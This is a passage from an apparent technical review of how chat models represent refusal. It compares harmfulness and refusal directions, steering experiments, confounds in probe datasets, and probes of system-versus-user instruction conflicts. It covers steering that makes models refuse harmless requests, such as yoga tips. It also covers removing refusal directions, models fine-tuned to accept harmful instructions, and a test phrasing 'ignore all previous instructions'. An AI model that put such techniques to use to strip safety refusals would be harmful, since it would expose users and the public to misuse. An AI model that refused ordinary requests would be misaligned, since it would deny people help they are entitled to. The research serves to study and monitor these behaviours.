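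One of the paper's examples shows why this is hard to settle by steering alone. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally lists them. With the direction added, it refused, saying that yoga can be dangerous and potentially harmful. The direction may have changed the model's assessment of yoga, or it may only have triggered a refusal, after which the model gave the reason that usually accompanies one.

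*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards et al., 2026) still calls the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) does the same, with 450 prompts of each kind. The name matters little in studies that only test whether a direction changes how often a model refuses. It matters more when researchers use the direction as a measurement, because "the model represented this request as harmful" and "the model is about to refuse" are different findings.

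### Two features and two labels

A small example shows how little the choice of label can matter. Suppose the activations contain only two features, harm (the request is harmful) and refusal (the model is going to refuse), with perpendicular vectors of equal length. There are equally many harmful and harmless requests, and the model refuses 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Different labels then give these weights in the difference of means:

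| Positive examples | Negative examples | Weight of harm | Weight of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | 1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Refused | Accepted | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 1 |
| Refused and harmful | Accepted and harmless | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, among requests with the same reply | Harmless | 1 | 0 |
| Refused, among requests that are equally harmful | Accepted | 0 | 1 |

Labelling by harm gives the direction (1, 0.8) and labelling by refusal gives (0.8, 1). Their cosine similarity is

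(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) / (1² + 0.8²) = 1.6 / 1.64 ≈ 0.98

so they are only about 13 degrees apart. A researcher who switched from one label to the other would see almost no change and might conclude that the definition doesn't matter. But each direction is a mixture of the two features. Holding one feature fixed gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.

In the third row, the researcher discards harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. This common refinement removes the examples that could distinguish harm from refusal.

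The two labels agree less when a model refuses less reliably. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that the chat model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refused only about 17% of requests at the highest level of severity. If a model refuses 17% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, labelling by harm gives the direction (1, 0.17) and labelling by refusal gives (0.55, 1), with a cosine of 0.62 between them. The usual recipe would then find a direction that mostly represents harm.

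It is not clear which label Reblitz-Richardson used. Reblitz-Richardson cites Arditi and colleagues for the refusal direction but describes it as the difference between requests the model refuses and requests it complies with. In an appendix, the same contrast is labelled harmful versus harmless. OLMo-3 refuses so rarely that the two labels could give quite different directions.

### Filling all four cells

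*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the examples that the refined recipe excludes. It sorts plain requests into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The models were chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

They first computed the clusters for the two groups where the model behaved as intended, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. They then checked which cluster the other two groups were closer to, at two different tokens:

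| Group | Closer cluster at the last token of the instruction | Closer cluster at the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the user's instruction, the requests group by whether they are harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, after the template tokens, they group by what the model will do. Zhao and colleagues also examined the other template tokens and the last few tokens of the instruction, but the requests grouped by harm in all the models only at the last token of the instruction.

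The clustering shows which feature is larger at a token, but it doesn't show that the other is absent. Let the harm vector have length *a* and the refusal vector length *b*. Refused harmful requests are at (*a*, *b*) and accepted harmless ones at (0, 0). An accepted harmful request is at (*a*, 0), a distance *b* from the first cluster and *a* from the second. A refused harmless request is at (0, *b*), with the distances reversed. If *a* is larger than *b*, both groups join the cluster that matches their harmfulness, and if *b* is larger, the one that matches the reply. The results are consistent with the model representing both features at both tokens, with harm stronger at the first and refusal stronger at the second.

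*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) got a different result when it replicated the recipe of Arditi and colleagues. It plotted refused harmful requests, answered harmless requests and wrongly refused harmless requests along the resulting direction. The wrongly refused requests overlapped with the answered ones, so a high score did not indicate a refusal. In the two-feature picture, harm must have dominated this direction. This may be because the study chose the layer that best separated the groups. Harmful and harmless requests differ so much in content that this rule could easily favour a layer where the direction mainly tracks harm. The paper attributes the rule to Arditi and colleagues, but they selected by the effect on replies.

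Zhao and colleagues raise another objection to their own reading of the last prompt token. The model might accept some harmful requests because it mistakes them for harmless ones, and refuse some harmless requests for the reverse reason. The requests would then group by perceived harm at both tokens, and the model would not need a separate representation of refusal. The groupings at the end of the instruction are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, but the model could still revise its judgement over the next few tokens.

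The four cells are also less clean than they look. The mismatched cells are small, since a model that refuses 90% of 128 harmful requests leaves only about 13 accepted ones. And harm comes in degrees. The harmful requests that a model accepts are probably milder on average than the ones it refuses, and the harmless requests that it refuses probably look more suspicious than the ones it accepts. Suppose the average degree of harm is as follows:

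| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Harmless | 0.3 | 0 |

Refused and accepted requests within each row still differ in harm, by 0.4 in one row and 0.3 in the other. The average difference is 0.35, so the direction meant to capture only refusal is (0.35, 1), and its cosine with a pure harm direction is 0.33 instead of 0. Lu's separation of correctness from a model's own judgement had the same weakness.

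### Same examples, different token

Zhao and colleagues used the mismatched requests to interpret the two tokens. Their harmfulness direction is the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions at the last token of the instruction. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses both directions in a method for making models safer, describes the harmfulness direction as coming from the same harmful and harmless dataset as the refusal direction. The two directions differ in the token at which the activations are read. An operational definition of a concept therefore has to specify where the researcher reads the activations, as well as which examples count as positive.

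The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.1 in Llama 2. This is weaker evidence for two concepts than it seems, because a direction can change between tokens for other reasons. If the direction at the end of the instruction were pure harm, and the model used the same harm vector at both tokens, the refusal part of the second direction would have to be about ten times as long as its harm part. Harm would then have almost disappeared by the end of the prompt. Alternatively, the model may represent harm along a different vector at each token, so two perpendicular directions could both represent harm.

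How similar the harmfulness and refusal directions are also depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues computed both directions in Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The cosine similarity between the directions peaked around layer 12, then fell, and was lowest in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. A researcher who looked only at layer 12 would have much less reason to think that harmfulness and refusal are separate.

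Chua and colleagues also computed the directions from replies, averaging the activations over the first 32 tokens. For refusal, they subtracted the average activations for compliant replies to harmful requests from those for refusals of harmful requests, which holds harmfulness fixed. For harmfulness, they subtracted the average for compliant replies to harmless requests from the average for compliant replies to harmful ones, which holds compliance fixed. Both contrasts are close to those in the last two rows of the two-feature table. At layer 27, the prompt and reply directions for harmfulness were aligned, as were those for refusal, while the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular to each other.

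This is some evidence that the separation does not come only from the choice of token. However, the directions separated most clearly at layer 27, and all four were close together at layer 12. The calculation also lowers the cosine between the two reply directions, because the average for compliant replies to harmful requests is added in one and subtracted in the other. Anything peculiar to those replies therefore enters the two directions with opposite signs.

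### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues designed a test, the reply inversion task, in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They describe what the user wants and ask the model, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly", the kind of word that usually begins a helpful reply, if the prompt could cause harm, and "No", a word of refusal, if it couldn't.

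The slides by Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a harmless request to make a cake and a harmful request:

| Request | Answer without steering | Change to harmfulness direction | Adding refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model classify a harmless request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally leaves the answer at "No". The second result is weak evidence alone, because a direction with no effect would also leave the answer unchanged. The harmful request gives stronger evidence, because adding the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed at "Certainly". The direction seems to favour words of refusal whatever the question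 means.

This supports a distinction between the two directions, but it also narrows the concept of "refusal". A model that answers "No" to a question about harm is still answering the question. Refusing would mean declining to answer, which the instructions to reply with one of two words discourage. Zhao and colleagues accept much of this when they describe the refusal direction as representing surface-level signals. The test does not show whether the model also represents the decision to decline, separately from the words it uses to do so.

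The harmfulness direction could also have a simpler effect, such as making "Certainly" more likely. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against this, since the same direction makes models refuse harmless requests, which a general push toward agreement would not do. A stronger check would reverse the question, so that "Certainly" meant the request was safe. A direction that represents harm should then push the answer toward "No".

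Zhao and colleagues also examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. This training changed the models' replies but had little effect on whether their activations grouped harmful requests together. A monitor for harmful requests should therefore use the harmfulness direction, because the refusal signal may be missing in the very cases the monitor needs to catch. They built such a monitor, Latent Guard. On one set of harmful prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

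### The follow-up in other models

Reblitz-Richardson looked for the same separation in newer models, including GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson derived the harmfulness direction from pairs of requests matched in wording, such as requests for help embezzling an employer's money and help handling it honestly, which cancels much of the topic and phrasing. At the last token of the instruction, the direction separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations. Its cosine with the refusal direction, which was read at a later token, was 0.16.

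When Reblitz-Richardson read both directions at the last token of the instruction, the cosine between them was 0.977. The value is close to the one in the two-feature example by coincidence, but the explanation is similar. The examples used for the two directions overlap so much that, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, finding that refusal is about harm is close to a tautology at that token. The same model can therefore appear to have one concept or two, depending on which token the researcher reads.

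The paper also gives a reason to expect low cosines between directions read at different tokens. Activations at the last prompt token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in the four models tested, compared with more than 30 at ordinary content tokens in the three models with reported figures. Directions read at these two kinds of token might therefore be nearly perpendicular even if they represented related things. The cosine of 0.16 is consistent with separate concepts, but most of the evidence for them has to come from the steering tests.

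Those tests gave mixed results. In the reply inversion task, adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It initially flipped 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but in a repeat that included a random direction of the same size as a control, it flipped none and pushed answers slightly toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore relies only on the result from Qwen, the one newer model in which the test has worked.

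In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request to the other in matched pairs and measured how the score along the refusal direction changed. Copying only the part along the harmfulness direction produced 33% of the full effect in OLMo-3, 38% in Qwen2.5-7B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. Harm apparently causes only part of the refusal signal, as we would expect, because models also refuse for other reasons, such as being unable to do a task. The samples were small (42 pairs for OLMo-3 and 19 for Qwen), and the figures describe scores inside the model, not how often it refuses.

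Reblitz-Richardson also applied the refusal recipe to the base version of OLMo-3. The resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. Noise can't explain the difference, because each direction was almost identical when computed from different halves of the prompts. Reblitz-Richardson calls the base model's direction a weak precursor of refusal. But a base model has not been trained to refuse, so its direction presumably represents mostly the difference between the two kinds of request. The recipe returns a "refusal direction" for any model that represents harmful and harmless prompts differently, even if it never refuses.

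### Harmful requests have their own vocabulary

Even after harm is separated from refusal, the harm direction may not represent harm. Researchers usually take harmful requests from one kind of dataset and harmless requests from another, so the direction fully includes any difference in style between the datasets. Holding the model's reply fixed doesn't remove that difference.

Researchers tested for such differences by tracking harmfulness directions across 39 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, from the random starting point to the finished assistant. They used 1,000 harmful training prompts in each of seven categories, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations, and took harmless prompts from Alpaca. For every saved version and category, they computed the difference of means at the same middle layer and tested it on new prompts from the same sources.

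The AUROC was already very high near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. A network with random weights can't represent harm, but it still gives every word its own vector. A direction can therefore detect vocabulary, as the ambition probe could at layer 0 of Llama-3-8B.

The researchers then had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. In some categories, the AUROC of the early versions fell from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. If vocabulary had been the only cue and the paraphrasing had removed all of it, the AUROC would have fallen to about 0.5. For violence and privacy, the AUROC stayed near its maximum even at the random starting point, so those prompts must still have differed from the harmless ones in some superficial way.

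A different test set gave a more believable result. It paired harmful prompts with copies that replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the sentence structure. On these pairs, directions from the untrained model scored close to chance, and scores mostly rose during training. When the innocent copies were also paraphrased with a different structure, high scores reappeared early in training. Sentence structure is therefore enough to predict the label, even without harmful words.

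We can't tell from a high score on the original test how much of the finished assistant's harmfulness direction is just vocabulary. The direction may reflect more than vocabulary, since the assistant also did well on the rewritten prompts. The same problem affects comparisons between categories. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary with the type of risk, and in OLMo-3 the direction for privacy violations was unusually far from the others. But part of this arrangement also appeared in the random network, so it must partly reflect the words and structure of the prompts.

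Steering the finished assistant gave some evidence that these directions affect its behaviour. Adding a direction made the assistant refuse far more often, sometimes almost always, while subtracting one reduced refusals only modestly. The researchers take this asymmetry as a sign that harm is only one input to refusal. That explanation is plausible and agrees with Reblitz-Richardson's copying experiment, but the assistant refused only about 31% of the test prompts without steering, so its refusal rate had much more room to rise than to fall.

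## Different reasons for refusing

A model may decline a request to avoid harm, or because it lacks the information or ability to answer. Arditi and colleagues derived their refusal direction only from harmful requests. If a model represents all refusals in the same way, requests it declines for other reasons should give much the same direction.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this with eleven sets of requests from four public collections. Six sets concern safety and content rules, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern ability, covering requests that a text model can't carry out, such as transcribing a recording, and requests that treat the model as a person. Two contain requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last is meant to represent mistaken refusals of harmless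 requests. For each set, the team computed the difference of means between 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. Their main comparison uses layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at the template token just before the reply.

They describe the cosine similarities between the eleven directions as typically 0.4 to 0.6, with several pairs close to perpendicular. A clustering algorithm divided the directions into two groups that follow the reason for refusing. These figures summarize their table of cosines:

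| Pairs of directions | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the safety group (seven sets) | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Both from the ability and missing-information group (four sets) | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| One from each group | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

Four of the safety sets come from one collection, SorryBench, and differ only in the kind of unsafe content. Their refusal directions have cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.92 with each other. A researcher who varies only the kind of harm will therefore find a fairly consistent refusal direction, even in a model where varying the reason for refusing would reveal several.

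### Mistaken refusals

The eleventh set, "over-refusal", has a misleading name. It comes from XSTest, a collection of unsafe requests and safe ones that sound similar, such as how to annihilate bed bugs. According to the paper's appendix, the unsafe requests are the positive examples and the safe ones are the negatives. The set therefore gives another direction for harmful requests, which explains why it clusters with the safety sets.

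In a separate check in the appendix, Joad and colleagues did use mistaken refusals. They subtracted the average for harmless requests that the model answered from the average for those it refused. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual one, which compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. Noise can't explain much of this difference, since directions for mistaken refusals computed from different samples had a cosine of 0.77 with each other.

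The result fits the earlier evidence that a direction built from harmful requests represents harm more than refusal. However, the wrongly refused requests probably also have unusual features, such as violent verbs in innocent questions.

### What a shared set of harmless requests does

Ten of the eleven directions subtract harmless requests from the same pool, which can make unrelated categories look similar. Let *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ be the average activations for two kinds of declined request, and *μ*₀ the average for the harmless ones. The two directions are

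*w*₁ = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ and *w*₂ = *μ*₂ − *μ*₀

Suppose the three averages are equally far apart. They then form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between *w*₁ and *w*₂ is 60 degrees and its cosine is 0.5, even though the two kinds of declined request are no closer to each other than to the harmless ones.

For directions of similar length, the natural baseline for the cosine is therefore 0.5, not 0. Typical values of 0.4 to 0.6 are about what three unrelated sets of text would give. The SorryBench cosines are well above that, so those categories have something in common. The cosine between incomplete requests and harmful requests in another collection, WildGuardMix, is only 0.13, so these two kinds of declined request are probably farther from each other than from ordinary harmless requests. Drawing a fresh sample of harmless requests for each direction would hardly change this baseline, because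 the samples would have nearly the same average.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measures a related effect in a speech model by comparing emotion directions computed from the same ten speakers with directions computed from separate groups of speakers. Roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the shared voices.

The directions also depend on where the requests come from. The harmless requests come from WildGuardMix, but nine of the sets take their declined requests from SorryBench or a third collection, CoCoNot. Any difference in style between the collections therefore affects those directions. CoCoNot's safety direction is more similar to the directions for CoCoNot's ambiguous and unsupported requests (cosines of 0.72 and 0.69) than to the safety direction from WildGuardMix (0.66), even though ambiguous and unsupported requests are refused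 for reasons unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues point out that the clusters still follow the reason for refusing more than the collection.

Small samples have the opposite effect, because random noise makes directions look less alike. To measure this effect, the team drew repeated samples of 32 requests per class and compared the resulting directions. Within a category, the average cosine was 0.96 to 0.99. Noise of that size would reduce a true cosine of 0.60 to about 0.58, so it can't explain the low values. The check somewhat understates the noise for small categories, because their samples overlap. SorryBench has only 50 hate-speech requests, for example, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14. But the directions for larger categories were just as stable.

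The team also checked whether the directions reflect the topics of the requests. A language model assigned each declined request to one of 18 topics, without seeing which set it came from. Every set covered many topics, and politics and law appeared in all eleven. This rules out the simplest explanation, that each set has its own topic, but the sets could still contain the same topics in different proportions.

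In a more direct test, a language model rewrote the requests to keep the topic but change the reason for declining. The team recomputed the directions, used them to steer Gemma, and counted how many of 50 refusals gave the new reason. When safety requests became requests beyond the model's ability, the count rose from 6 to 26. In three rewrites that made other requests unsafe, it rose from 26 to between 30 and 33. The other two rewrites had no such effect. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions primarily track the reason for refusing, but the evidence is limited, because only one of the six rewrites produced a large change.

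### Steering with eleven directions

Although the directions differ, adding any of them makes Gemma refuse more. Joad and colleagues tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the highest strength, every direction made it refuse at least 98% of the harmful requests and 88% of the harmless ones. They describe this as a single control knob for refusal.

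At that strength, however, the model refuses nearly everything, so the directions' effects can hardly differ. At 60% of that strength, the four ability and missing-information directions made Gemma refuse 47% to 71% of the harmless requests, while the seven safety directions made it refuse 96% to 100%. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates near 50% even at the strength used for the main results. The claim that all the directions have nearly the same effect therefore holds best when the model is refusing almost everything. The team acknowledges that the curves differ at moderate strengths.

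The wording of the refusals differs more clearly. The researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. When they steered it with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and could not steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand the question. With the WildGuardMix direction, it replied that the theft was illegal and immoral.

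A language model then classified the replies to 25 harmful requests per direction. In Gemma, the two ability directions produced only refusals that cited the model's nature or limits, and 76% of the refusals from the incomplete-request direction treated the request as unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where the direction for treating the model as a person most often produced ordinary safety refusals. Because all the test requests were harmful, the model would normally give a safety refusal.

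Removing a direction is a different test from adding one. Removing the safety direction generally left some non-safety refusals in place, so non-safety refusals must depend partly on something else.

To explain why different directions have similar effects, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each set, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active for refused requests than for answered ones. They report that all eleven sets shared 893 of their top 1,000 features at layer 20. This figure can't be right, because another of their tables shows two sets sharing only 767. The overlap is still large, but the shared pool of harmless requests would produce some of it, just as it raises the cosines.

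### Harmful requests and questions about the model

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal information about the model itself, such as its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). They used the same Gemma model and layer, with ten requests of each kind and ten neutral questions, such as what the speed of light is. For each kind, they trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The two classifiers' directions had a cosine of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees.

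Both directions use the same neutral questions, which would tend to raise the cosine. Khindkar and Povarova try to rule out a distortion by training a classifier to directly separate the harmful requests from the questions about the model, which it does perfectly. But this only shows that the two kinds of request differ, which is obvious from their text. It doesn't show what the cosine would be with different neutral questions.

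The choice of estimator probably matters more. From the same ten harmful requests and ten neutral questions, the difference of means and the support vector machine gave harmful-request directions 47 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.68). Part of the 75-degree angle may therefore come from fitting a classifier with thousands of weights to twenty examples.

In the steering experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the difference-of-means direction for harmful requests while Gemma answered ten questions about itself, most of which it already declined to answer. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions. For instance, when told to reveal its safety guidelines, the steered model refused on the grounds that the information could harm others. The word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so some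 of the increase is just more formulaic wording.

In the reverse experiment, the direction for questions about the model raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" in refusals of harmful requests from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The paper reports that the two effects differ about tenfold, but the increases are 7.82 and 2.54, a ratio of about three. Even that comparison is rough, because the increases were measured with different word lists.

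### Refusing from ignorance

A tighter design gives each kind of refusal its own matched controls. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 groups of four requests. One group asks for these phone numbers:

| | Should be refused | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named woman in the user's apartment building | The building's management office |

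The team kept only groups in which all six models refused the two requests on the left and answered the two on the right. Three were standard Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models, and the other three were versions the team had trained further on both kinds of refusal. Each direction is the average difference between a refused request and its own control, which removes the effect of a shared pool.

The cosines between the ignorance and safety directions ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. The team used the layer with the highest value, which favours agreement, but the cosines stayed fairly high in later layers. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine was 0.71, far above the average of 0.42 between Joad and colleagues' two groups in the same model. One likely reason is the matching, since differences in topic and style found in only one category pull its direction away from the others.

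Matching can also make the cosine too high. In the example, both controls replace a person with an institution, so the difference between people and institutions enters both directions. This may be common in the dataset, because the instructions for writing the controls recommended public institutions on both sides. All the groups also come from 20 mostly sensitive areas, such as surveillance, fraud and malware. A model may still treat a request about a fictional target in one of these areas as suspicious, in which case the "ignorance" direction would partly represent harm.

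Son and colleagues' probes transferred better from safety refusals to ignorance refusals than the other way round. Those trained on safety refusals separated ignorance refusals from their controls with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on ignorance refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals. The team infers that safety refusals rely more on a shared decision to refuse. Confounds offer a simpler explanation. A probe trained on ignorance refusals can learn to recognize unfamiliar names, which doesn't help with safety requests, because their targets are realistic. A probe trained on safety refusals can't learn that shortcut, and it would do well on ignorance requests if those look somewhat harmful.

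Other designs give quite different numbers. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, also used matched controls, with 64 pairs for each of three reasons: an ambiguous question, a question about something fictional, and a harmful request. Unlike Son and colleagues, they used different templates for each reason. "Who wrote the novel …?" was a template for missing knowledge, and "Write a tutorial on how to …" was one for harm. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, combined three kinds of unanswerable question (missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false premises) into one direction and compared it with the usual direction for harmful requests. These are the cosines between safety and other reasons for refusing:

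| Study | Model | Negative examples | Cosine with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Six models, 7–9 billion parameters | Matched controls, same templates for both reasons | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Three models, 8–12 billion | Separate datasets for each reason | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Mostly one shared pool | −0.06 to 0.72 |
| Khindkar and Povarova | Gemma 2 9B | Ten shared neutral questions | 0.25 |
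| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Matched controls, different templates for each reason | 0.09 and 0.19 |

The models, layers and estimators also vary, so the table can't isolate the effect of the examples. Itai and colleagues compared directions from slightly different layers, which may have lowered their values. But the three studies that include Gemma 2 9B cover most of the range of values, so the same model can seem to have largely the same direction for different reasons for refusing, or quite separate directions, depending on the study.

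### Two questions about whether refusal is one thing

The steering results are more uniform than the cosines. When Lim and colleagues steered models with the direction for unanswerable questions, the models declined questions they had been willing to answer. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama 3.1 replied under this steering that there was no record of any such person, while under steering with the safety direction it replied that it couldn't provide information on that. Across the three models, 87% to 96% of valid replies under the unanswerable direction cited reasons such as missing information or a false premise, and at least 96% under the safety direction cited safety. The two kinds of refusal are not independent, however, because weakening the direction for unanswerable questions also weakened safety refusals, even though no harmful requests were used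 to derive that direction.

Itai and colleagues found a similar influence in reverse. When they subtracted their safety direction, Qwen3-4B answered a question about a fictional character with the name of an invented actress, where it had previously expressed uncertainty. The cosine similarity between those two directions was only 0.19.

Directions that are far apart can have the same effect. Suppose that later layers turn one direction, *r*, into a refusal. Two other directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with *r*, and their remaining parts are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between them is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so they are about 76 degrees apart. But adding either one at double strength moves the activation as far along *r* as adding *r* itself. The remaining parts could affect the reason the model gives for refusing. If the eleven directions have different cosines with *r*, that would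 also explain why some need more strength than others before the model refuses everything.

Two directions may affect behaviour similarly even when they are nearly orthogonal. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares difference-of-means vectors with vectors optimized directly to change a model's behaviour. The cosines between them never exceeded 0.04 in absolute value, but their effects on behaviour were comparable.

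The cosine between two directions therefore measures how similarly two sets of examples differ from their controls, while steering tests whether two changes to the activations lead to the same behaviour. Separate directions can help a monitor report why a model refused. But a low cosine doesn't show that making a model claim ignorance less often will leave its safety refusals unaffected, so developers have to test those refusals after the change.

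## One behavioural label and three directions in instruction conflicts

Studies that define a concept differently often also use different estimators to compute a direction from their examples, so a low cosine between their directions could come from the estimator rather than the definition. The estimator's effect is easiest to measure when the labels stay the same and only the estimator changes.

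### Labelling which instruction wins

A chat model takes instructions from the developer's system prompt, which is supposed to take priority, and from the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when the two conflict. It uses 41 pairs of instructions that no single reply can satisfy, such as writing in the past tense and in the present tense. One instruction goes in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and then they are swapped. Each arrangement is combined with 50 tasks, five phrasings of the system prompt and five of the user's message, one of which tells the model to ignore all previous instructions. This makes 41 × 2 × 50 × 25 = 102,500 conflicts per model.

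A program checked which instruction each reply followed, so the labels depend only on the output. Such labels are easy to produce but can be wrong. For example, the check for the present tense mostly looked for past-tense verbs, so a reply in the future tense could pass as present.

When Llama-3.1-8B received only one of the instructions, it complied more than 94% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, it followed the system prompt only 10% of the time.

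### Three directions from the same labels

The team balanced the two outcomes and computed directions with three estimators: the difference of means, a version corrected for the covariance of the activations, and logistic regression. They also trained a classifier that sees no activations, only facts about the prompt. These are the best balanced accuracies, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Covariance-corrected | Facts about the prompt |
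|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The Llama results come from the last token of the prompt, at layers 14, 20 and 26 respectively. The corrected direction did best at the last token of the reply in Qwen and at the first token of the reply in gpt-oss. Those two figures therefore don't show that the outcome is readable before the model starts to answer.

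The three directions in Llama are far apart. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine similarity is 0.022 between the difference of means and the corrected direction, 0.069 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the corrected direction and logistic regression. Pairs of random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012. The three similarities ranked in the same order in the other two models.

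An accuracy of 0.81 means more than six times as many errors as 0.97, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the probes as equally accurate. They also describe the three directions as normals to the same separating hyperplane, but a hyperplane has only one normal direction, so the probes must have three different boundaries.

As with the truth probes, though, directions with low cosine similarity can still classify most prompts the same way. If one classifier is right on 81% of a set of prompts and another on 97%, both must be right on at least 78% of them.

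### How much the prompt gives away

The classifier without activations takes as input which conflict the prompt contains, which phrasings it uses, and which instruction is in the system prompt. It reaches 0.80 in Llama because the model follows the system prompt much more often in some conflicts than in others. The difference of means is hardly better than this classifier in any of the three models.

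The activations probably add less than the 17 percentage points between 0.80 and 0.97 that Balp-Straffon and colleagues credit to them. Suppose a model always answers in English when one instruction asks for English and the other for Spanish. The label is then "system" if the system prompt asks for English and "user" if it asks for Spanish, so the prompt determines it completely. But the classifier adds one score for the conflict and another for the arrangement, and the second score has to be the same in all 41 conflicts. It therefore can't learn that the arrangement matters in opposite ways in different conflicts, whereas the activations could easily distinguish the arrangements.

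Two further results support this explanation. In Qwen and gpt-oss, probes trained and tested at the end of the system prompt also did well. The model hasn't processed the user's instruction at that token, so its activations can't contain a decision between the two instructions. Directions trained on one category of conflict, such as formatting, also transferred poorly to the others, whereas a general signal for which instruction the model will follow should have transferred. In Qwen, the corrected direction averaged 0.68 within a category and 0.50 across categories.

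Other behavioural labels need the same check. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would refuse a question or confidently invent an answer, and compared them with the best of four classifiers based on the question alone. The probes did better by 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 in Qwen3-1.7B, but by only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, a difference within the noise. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes predicting whether a model will intervene do only modestly better than a classifier of the input text before the model has reasoned, but substantially better afterwards.

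### Why the estimators disagree

Let *d* be the difference between the two class averages, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. When a direction *w* scores the activations, the class averages are *w*·*d* apart and the variance within each class is *w*ᵀΣ*w*. The difference of means uses *w* = *d* and ignores Σ. The corrected direction maximizes the separation relative to the spread:

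(*w*·*d*)² / (*w*ᵀΣ*w*)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σ*w* must be proportional to *d*, which gives

*w* = Σ⁻¹*d*

Take two dimensions with *d* = (1, 0), so the classes differ only in the first. Both dimensions have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8:

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and Σ⁻¹*d* = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

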